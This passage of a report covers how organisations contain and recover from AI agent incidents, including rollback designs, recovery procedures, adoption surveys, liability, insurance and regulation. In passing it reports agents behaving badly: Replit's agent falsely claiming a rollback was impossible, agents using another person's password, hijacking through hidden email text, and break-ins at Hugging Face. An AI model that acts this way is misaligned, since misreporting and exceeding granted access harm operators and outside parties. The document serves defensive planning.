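Whether an action can be undone also depends on what the agent did earlier. Loading a web page normally changes nothing, but once an agent has read private data, the request could leak that data. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats such requests as irreversible unless the destination is on an allowlist. They tested this rule on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The software would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires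 approval only before changes would have required it for 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software needed only nine more approvals than the simpler rule.

The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue of 536 tools lists 31 as restorable. When Sufi reviewed those 31 using an AI system's suggestions, 30 ended up in a class that is harder to recover from. Because Sufi coauthored the catalogue, his review isn't an independent check, but the result suggests that firms should test an undo command before relying on it.

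### What recovery requires

A coding agent that can delete both a database and its backups could destroy both in a single mistake. A firm should therefore keep backups under a separate account that the agent can't use, in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. Staff also need to practise restoring the backups. They shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover, since Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't.

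To reverse only the agent's changes, staff need a log with the old value, the new value, the time and the account responsible for each change. A log containing only "record updated" may help them detect an incident but lacks the details they need to repair it.

Replacing a compromised machine is usually safer than cleaning it, because staff may miss a file that the agent or an attacker altered. To replace it, staff delete the machine and build a new one from a clean image, a copy of its software saved before the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA list clean recovery baselines among the basic preparations for an incident. The firm has to protect the image as carefully as its backups, because rebuilding from an altered image could bring the problem back.

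Staff should also replace every credential the agent held, created or could have read. Companies are often slow to do this. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reported that 64% of the valid ones it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break*, 2026). Replacing a credential can break any program that uses it, so a list of those programs makes replacement faster.

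An agent's memory can cause the problem to recur even on a new machine with new credentials. If the hostile message led the purchasing assistant to save a note that the supplier now receives mail at a different address, the assistant would send its next reply there. Staff therefore have to check saved notes, standing instructions, scheduled tasks and any shared documents the agent reads. The agencies recommend identifying such persistence mechanisms in advance, including any way an agent could copy the model itself.

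Notes that were accurate when an agent wrote them can also cause errors after a rollback. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that what an agent retains about its environment may then be out of date. If an agent's notes record that it has finished the first 1,200 customers, and staff then restore the database to an earlier state, the agent may start at customer 1,201 and never redo the erased work.

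The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice for repairing it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey Hearing, said in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it.

### How a full rollback destroys good work

Restoring a snapshot removes every change made after it was taken, including legitimate changes by other people. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, in some cases someone else edited it afterward, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

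| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erased the person's work | Erased the person's work |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the person's | Left the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to identify who changed what. When two edits overlap, a person has to decide which parts to keep.

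The researchers found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row. The deletion would pass a recovery test that only compares the result with the starting state.

These tests used simple, made-up files and databases, and nobody changed them during recovery. A busy company database would be harder to repair.

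### Two hours of wrong addresses

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to tidy its customer database. At noon, a fault in the agent's code starts replacing customers' delivery addresses with those of other customers, 600 an hour. Staff stop the agent at two, after 1,200 wrong changes. Customers keep placing 60 orders an hour throughout. The shop takes a snapshot at half past every hour, so the last clean one is from 11:30. The snapshots from 12:30 and 1:30 contain 300 and 900 wrong addresses. If the shop kept only its two latest snapshots, it would have no clean one.

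Restoring the whole 11:30 snapshot would correct the addresses but erase the 150 orders placed in the two and a half hours since. The shop would have those customers' money but no record of what they had bought.

Staff can avoid this by combining the snapshot with the log:

1. They hold new orders in a queue, so that the database doesn't change during the repair.
2. They load the 11:30 snapshot onto a clean machine.
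3. They replay every logged change since 11:30 except the agent's. This restores the orders and any address changes that customers made themselves.
4. They check the result, switch the shop to the repaired database and release the queue.

In step 3, staff copy the logged entries into the database without running the checkout software again, because rerunning it would charge every card and send every confirmation a second time.

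Suppose that ten of the 1,200 affected customers had updated their address after the snapshot but before the agent overwrote it, another 20 noticed the wrong address and corrected it, and 12 others placed orders that went through with a stranger's address. Replaying the log reproduces those 12 errors because the wrong addresses are now part of genuine orders, so staff have to look for them separately.

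| What the incident affected | How staff deal with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,170 addresses | Take them from the snapshot | Restored |
| 30 addresses that customers had changed themselves | Replay the log | Restored |
| 150 orders | Replay the log | Recovered, 12 with a wrong address |
| 9 of those 12 orders, still in the warehouse | Correct the address | Repaired |
| The other 3, already dispatched | Send replacements | Compensated at the shop's expense |
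| 32 customers who saw a stranger's address | Tell the people whose addresses they saw | Irreversible |

If staff trust the log, they can repair the live database instead. They would reset the 1,180 addresses that still have the agent's value and leave the 20 that customers corrected. This is faster and doesn't change any orders, though staff must still find the 12 orders with wrong addresses. But it works only if the agent had its own account, since otherwise staff can't use the log to tell its changes from an employee's.

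Without a usable log, the shop would lose every order since the last clean snapshot. Even with snapshots every five minutes, it would lose at least 120 orders, because two hours passed before anyone stopped the agent. Stopping the agent after half an hour would cut the loss to 60 orders, even with hourly snapshots.

### From GoEX to staged commits

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the earliest designs for undoing agents' actions. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. GoEX therefore lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps or reverses the result.

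GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. With *reversal*, the model writes an opposite command, which GoEX can test on a small imitation of the database. Other people can keep working in the meantime, but the command may be wrong. With *versioning*, the database holds the change as provisional until the user accepts or cancels it. Cancelling is guaranteed to undo the change, but this method is slower, and others may have to wait.

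For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending email, GoEX limits what the agent can access. The paper reports no tests of how often the undo commands work. For new commands, GoEX lets the model be wrong at most once and records the result, which is reasonable for a chat message but not for a customer database.

Several later systems use compensation, an idea database researchers developed in the 1980s for long transactions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task. If the task fails, it runs these actions in reverse order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent creates a customer account and then places an order on it, the software should cancel the order before it closes the account. *POLAR* itself works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before giving approval.

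*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and looks up a matching compensation when something fails. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because it would skip compensating for a payment made with an unlisted tool. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead treats an unknown action as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is safer.

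Compensation can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that restores local files from a snapshot and runs compensating actions for changes on other computers. Those remote changes can be repaired only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A supplier may refuse to cancel an order, for instance, or a customer may already have withdrawn a mistaken refund.

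A *staged commit* avoids much of this repair work by delaying when changes become permanent. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of that name. In it, the agent edits a private copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The software checks the whole task before it releases the changes and messages or discards them. This check can expose a problem that no single step reveals, such as an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it and prepares to post the summary to a chat channel.

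Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks, each with a harmful effect. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. When a person approved each flagged action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably do less well on other tasks.

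They also compared Cordon's rollback with Git, the program most developers use to keep a history of their code. In each of 15 trials, an agent damaged a project and the researchers tried to undo the changes. Work could continue in all 15 trials after a rollback with Cordon, but in none after using Git's ordinary restore and reset commands. Those commands left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track. Adding a command that deletes such files let work continue in 12 trials. The other three failed because Git did not fully restore file permissions that had been changed.

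Cordon can only hold back actions that pass through it. Once it has released a message or payment, it keeps a record to help with compensation but can't take the action back.

Rollback mechanisms remain uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other information over time, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Damage in other organisations

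A firm can restore its own database without asking anyone, but it can't make a supplier delete an email. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings according to who governs the agents. Each offers different options for recovery:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can stop them all and restore all the systems they changed.
- **Several organisations share agreed rules**, as on a trading platform. The rules could let either side cancel an agent's order within a day, but each organisation still has to carry out its part.
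- **Agents meet on the open internet.** There may be no common authority, and a firm may not even know whom to ask.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared rollback systems for undoing agents' actions. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. The operator of a channel between agents could likewise remove a self-replicating message before more agents read it. Two firms could also agree to reverse a deal if an independent third party found that one firm's agent had manipulated the other's.

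Firms that would have to reverse transactions may resist. Chan and colleagues note that an online merchant can't plan well if customers' agents might cancel orders at any time. Easy rollback could also create moral hazard, because developers and users would have less reason to prevent mistakes if someone else paid to undo them. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance premiums or deductibles, so that those who cause the mistakes bear part of the cost. Governments could also require rollback where its benefits outweigh merchants' losses, much as US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

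Even willing partners may not know which actions to reverse, because the logs may belong to another company. Jenkins and colleagues call for research on when the duty to compensate or repair should pass from one party to another. Firms that connect their agents could settle this by contract, along with who keeps which logs and how quickly each firm must hand them over.

Recovery across organisations can also create new errors. If a firm asks its bank to return a payment and gets no answer, the bank may already have acted, and repeating the request could return the money twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends treating the result as unknown until the other service confirms it. Cordon attaches a unique key to each outgoing action, and the receiving service can use that key to recognise a repeat.

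### Before the agents resume

NIST, NSA and CISA give only one practice for the recovery stage, which is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. Restoring the old containment isn't enough, because it allowed the incident. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, but agents found new flaws in it within days.

Combined with the agencies' advice on preparation, the practice suggests these conditions for the online shop:

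- Staff know how the fault happened and have closed that route.
- They have replaced the agent's credentials and checked its memory, instructions and scheduled tasks.
- The agent has less access than before, such as permission to edit phone numbers but not addresses.
- People and AI systems have tested the new limits, and staff have rehearsed the shutdown.
- Staff have checked the repaired data and saved a fresh backup that the agent can't reach.

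Staff can check the first condition by giving the agent the original task on a copy of the database. They would need 59 runs in a row without the fault to be 95% confident that the agent would repeat it in less than 5% of runs.

The shop can then restore the agent's access in stages. At first the agent only proposes changes, and an employee applies them. Later it edits the live database but pauses after every 200 changes so that staff can check a sample. If staff never find the cause, they could let the agent keep working, but only on a copy of the database with customers' personal details removed. If the fault recurred, it would not corrupt the live database or expose anyone's address.

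## Whether organisations are putting containment in place

The online shop could repair its database because its staff had kept a log and a clean snapshot and could tell the agent's changes from everyone else's. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many organisations that use agents have made few such preparations. Most of these surveys were run or paid for by companies or industry bodies that sell security products or training, and so had a commercial reason to look for gaps.

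### How common the safeguards are

The most detailed figures come from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). EMA ran the survey for Cequence, which sells software for controlling agents. All respondents work at organisations that have at least 1,000 employees and are deploying or evaluating agents.

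The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 285 professionals in autumn 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity-management software, financed the survey and helped write the questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association that sells AI courses and credentials, polled more than 3,400 people who work in auditing, security, privacy and related fields.

| Safeguard | Share that have it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
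| Automated central list of agents | 53% | EMA for Cequence |
| Real-time list of agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance for Strata |
| Separate identity for every agent, required and enforced | 54.5% | EMA for Cequence |
| Least privilege | 32.7% | EMA for Cequence |
| Automated detection and containment within minutes | 32.2% | EMA for Cequence |
| Documented shutdown process, regularly tested | 12% | ISACA |

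The two figures for listing agents differ partly because a real-time list is a stricter standard. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the rest of EMA's breakdown, in which 18% keep a manual list and 28% can see only some of their agents. EMA counts both groups as lacking a reliable list, though a manual one may be good enough for a firm with five agents.

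In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run under a person's identity. Both practices make an incident harder to investigate and stop.

The least-privilege figures are the most worrying, because so many respondents think they have no problem. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only a third gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61% were confident without having this safeguard.

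Some organisations review permissions without narrowing them. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a review. The figure comes from Syskit, which sells tools for managing that software. The Cloud Security Alliance found a higher figure, 68%, in its January 2026 survey, but only 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents. A thief can use an abandoned agent if its credentials still work. The Paypers reports from the same survey that only 11% of organisations automatically blocked the action when an agent exceeded its scope.

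ISACA's 12% for tested shutdowns is uncertain because another 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. Excluding them raises the share to about 20%. The poll also asked about AI systems in general rather than agents specifically, and an auditor may not know what the engineers have rehearsed. Even so, 56% couldn't say how long a shutdown would take, which is a bad sign because someone has to know that whenever an incident happens.

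None of these figures covers recovery. A company that can stop an agent within a minute may never have practised restoring data the agent has damaged. The percentages also count organisations rather than agents, so they don't show how much of the most dangerous access is under control. People tend to overrate their own organisation's controls, as EMA's respondents apparently did, while the sponsors' interest in finding gaps pushes the results the other way. The exact numbers are doubtful, but they would have to be very wrong for least privilege or tested shutdowns to be normal practice.

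### Why access stays wide

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, which came last. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for isolating systems from one another, attributes this to the difficulty of specifying what a new agent needs and a reluctance to interrupt work that is going well. He says organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes".

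Firms also have an economic reason to give agents wide access, because others bear part of the losses from incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access saves a firm $200,000 a year more than narrow access would, but adds $300,000 a year to expected losses from incidents. If the firm bears $100,000 of those losses and its customers and suppliers bear the rest, wide access makes the firm $100,000 a year better off but leaves the firm, customers and suppliers $100,000 a year worse off in total. The firm would choose narrow access if it had to pay for all the losses.

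Even full liability gives firms too little incentive to guard against the largest incidents, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. If a firm with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in losses, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is at most $500,000.

Inside a company, likewise, the sales department may get the benefit of an agent while the security team gets the blame for a leak. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who approved the agent should answer for what it does, and the security chief for the limits placed on it. Few organisations assign responsibility that clearly. In ISACA's poll, 20% of respondents didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

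### Liability and supplier contracts

Nandakumara says regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for it, rather than the vendor. In an early case, which involved a chatbot rather than an agent, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

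A supplier may also be at fault, as when thieves stole Drift's tokens from Salesloft's systems. But the contract may limit how much a customer can recover by suing its supplier. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued anyway, and in 2025 a judge let it pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which such caps may not apply.

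A cap on the AI supplier's liability leaves most of a large loss with the deployer. That gives the deployer a reason to limit its agents, but it weakens the supplier's reason to make them safe. The cap doesn't bind people outside the contract, such as the companies whose prices the purchasing assistant leaked. To recover their losses, they would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care and breached it, which is difficult without the deployer's logs.

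### Insurers are writing AI out

Insurance could improve these incentives if insurers charged less to firms that limit their agents, but in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid the risk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers increasingly ask US state regulators for permission to use three standard exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

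These exclusions matter less for an office assistant, because a leaked contract or a mistaken payment usually causes a purely financial loss, which firms normally insure under cyber or professional liability policies. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies too, and that most clients haven't checked their cover.

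*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that the cyber insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are still reviewing their policy wording after the summer's incidents. One difficulty is deciding whether an autonomous AI system fits the definition of an attacker. If hidden text in an email hijacks an AI purchasing assistant, the loss looks much like a hack. If the assistant uses a colleague's password without being told to, a policy that requires an outside attacker may not cover the loss. If it overwrites a year of order history in a file it was allowed to edit, there has been no unauthorised access.

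Many insurance policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over which policy applies, according to a warning reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss: a payment fraud using faked voices or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms somebody else, and an outage at a major AI supplier. Each involves different policies, but *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the report doesn't say which policy would pay for which loss. Munich Re, Armilla AI and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI risks such as false outputs, poor performance and copyright claims.

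Insurers have good reason to be careful. Rooprai and Saini cite a Munich Re estimate that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, and the Binance theft alone was more than 40% of that. An insurer that covers a thousand firms using the same agent also can't count on their losses averaging out.

An insurance exclusion can encourage containment, because the firm that controls the agent's access then bears the loss, but only if the firm knows about the exclusion before it makes a claim. Exclusions also leave third parties worse off, since an uninsured firm may be unable to pay what it owes them.

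### The advice of six cyber agencies

In spring 2026, six government agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The authors are ASD's ACSC, which is Australia's cyber security centre, CISA and the NSA from the United States, and the national centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They divide the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, attackers break into a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherit the agent's access, and change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes.
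- **Design and configuration:** the system is badly set up, for instance because it checks permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or obeys somebody it shouldn't. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** connected agents and tools pass errors or attacks to one another.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which agent or design choice caused an outcome.

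Much of the agencies' advice matches the controls that researchers and OpenAI recommend, such as short-lived credentials, separate identities, rollback and access that grows in stages. They add that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs. For repetitive work, they suggest considering whether using a simpler solution or dropping the task would carry less risk than using an agent.

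Their most demanding advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The purchasing assistant would not meet this condition, since the manager's mailbox contains contracts, and neither would many of the office agents on sale. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Yet in the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of companies let AI take decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier.

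### Binding rules

This guidance is voluntary, as are the ten US practices for handling incidents. The binding rules mostly concern the harm itself or the developers of the largest models, and few specify how an ordinary company should contain an agent.

In the EU, data protection law requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk, to report within 72 hours any breach likely to put people at risk, and to compensate people for damage caused by violations. These duties apply whether a thief or an AI agent caused the breach. The AI Act adds duties for developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers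 3%* (2026).

A revised EU directive on product liability is due to cover software sold after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed private data without proving that the maker was negligent. Companies can't claim under it, so it would help someone whose AI assistant erased their family photographs but not a firm whose agent deleted its customer records.

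The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, every state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, and some industries have stricter rules.

### Three tests of who answers for an agent

The incidents of summer 2026 will test how far existing law applies. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Because OpenAI built and ran the agents, a ruling might offer little guidance for cases where one company develops an agent and another deploys it.

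The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation could establish what developers owe customers to whom they promise safety, but most victims of the break-ins were not such customers.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to formally investigate both companies, possibly within the month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the best-documented break-ins, which happened during these tests.

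### Help for victims and the cost of strict controls

Parnes's complaint that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed applies to much of this official advice. The six agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but focus mainly on how organisations protect and manage their own systems. NIST, NSA and CISA want agent operators to coordinate with affected parties. But neither document gives outsiders a right to see the logs, have the agent stopped or receive compensation.

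Hugging Face could protect itself because it had its own monitoring and skilled staff. A small company might never learn that somebody else's agent had been in its systems. Voluntary guidance could still help such a company in court if a judge treated it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

Companies that use agents worry that strict controls will make the agents not worth using. An agent that is limited to low-risk work and must ask before every important step could save so little time that employees connect an unapproved one instead. One control, CaMeL, reduced task completion by about 7 percentage points in its designers' tests, and by about 13 when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it with the two strongest models they tried.

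This objection applies more to some controls than others. Giving an agent its own account, cancelling the credentials of abandoned pilots and rehearsing a shutdown barely reduce what the agent can do, yet many organisations haven't taken these steps. Limits on which tasks an agent may attempt reduce it much more, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest limits for agents that can make payments, delete data or publish content.

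### What would show that incentives are changing

Insurers' prices would be good evidence of whether organisations are putting containment in place. If insurers began to charge less to firms with least privilege and tested shutdowns, or refused to cover firms without them, finance directors could see what containment is worth. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risks, says insurers are still excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

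One sign of change would be suppliers agreeing in their contracts to higher caps on their liability for losses that their own agents cause. Court judgments or settlements that compensate third parties would matter more to those parties, because fines go to the government and contracts protect only the companies that signed them.

Repeating the surveys with the same questions would help show whether containment is spreading. In ISACA's poll, the share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, but a policy is easy to write, so the share with a tested shutdown (12%) is a better figure to follow. With 3,400 respondents in each year and similar samples, a rise of about two percentage points in that share would be too large to attribute to chance. EMA's survey of 202 respondents could reliably detect a change in the share using least privilege only if it were about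 nine points or more.

Direct measurement would be better than any of these polls. An auditor could pick a hundred deployed agents at random, compare the access each has with the access it used in the past month, and time how long staff take to shut it off.
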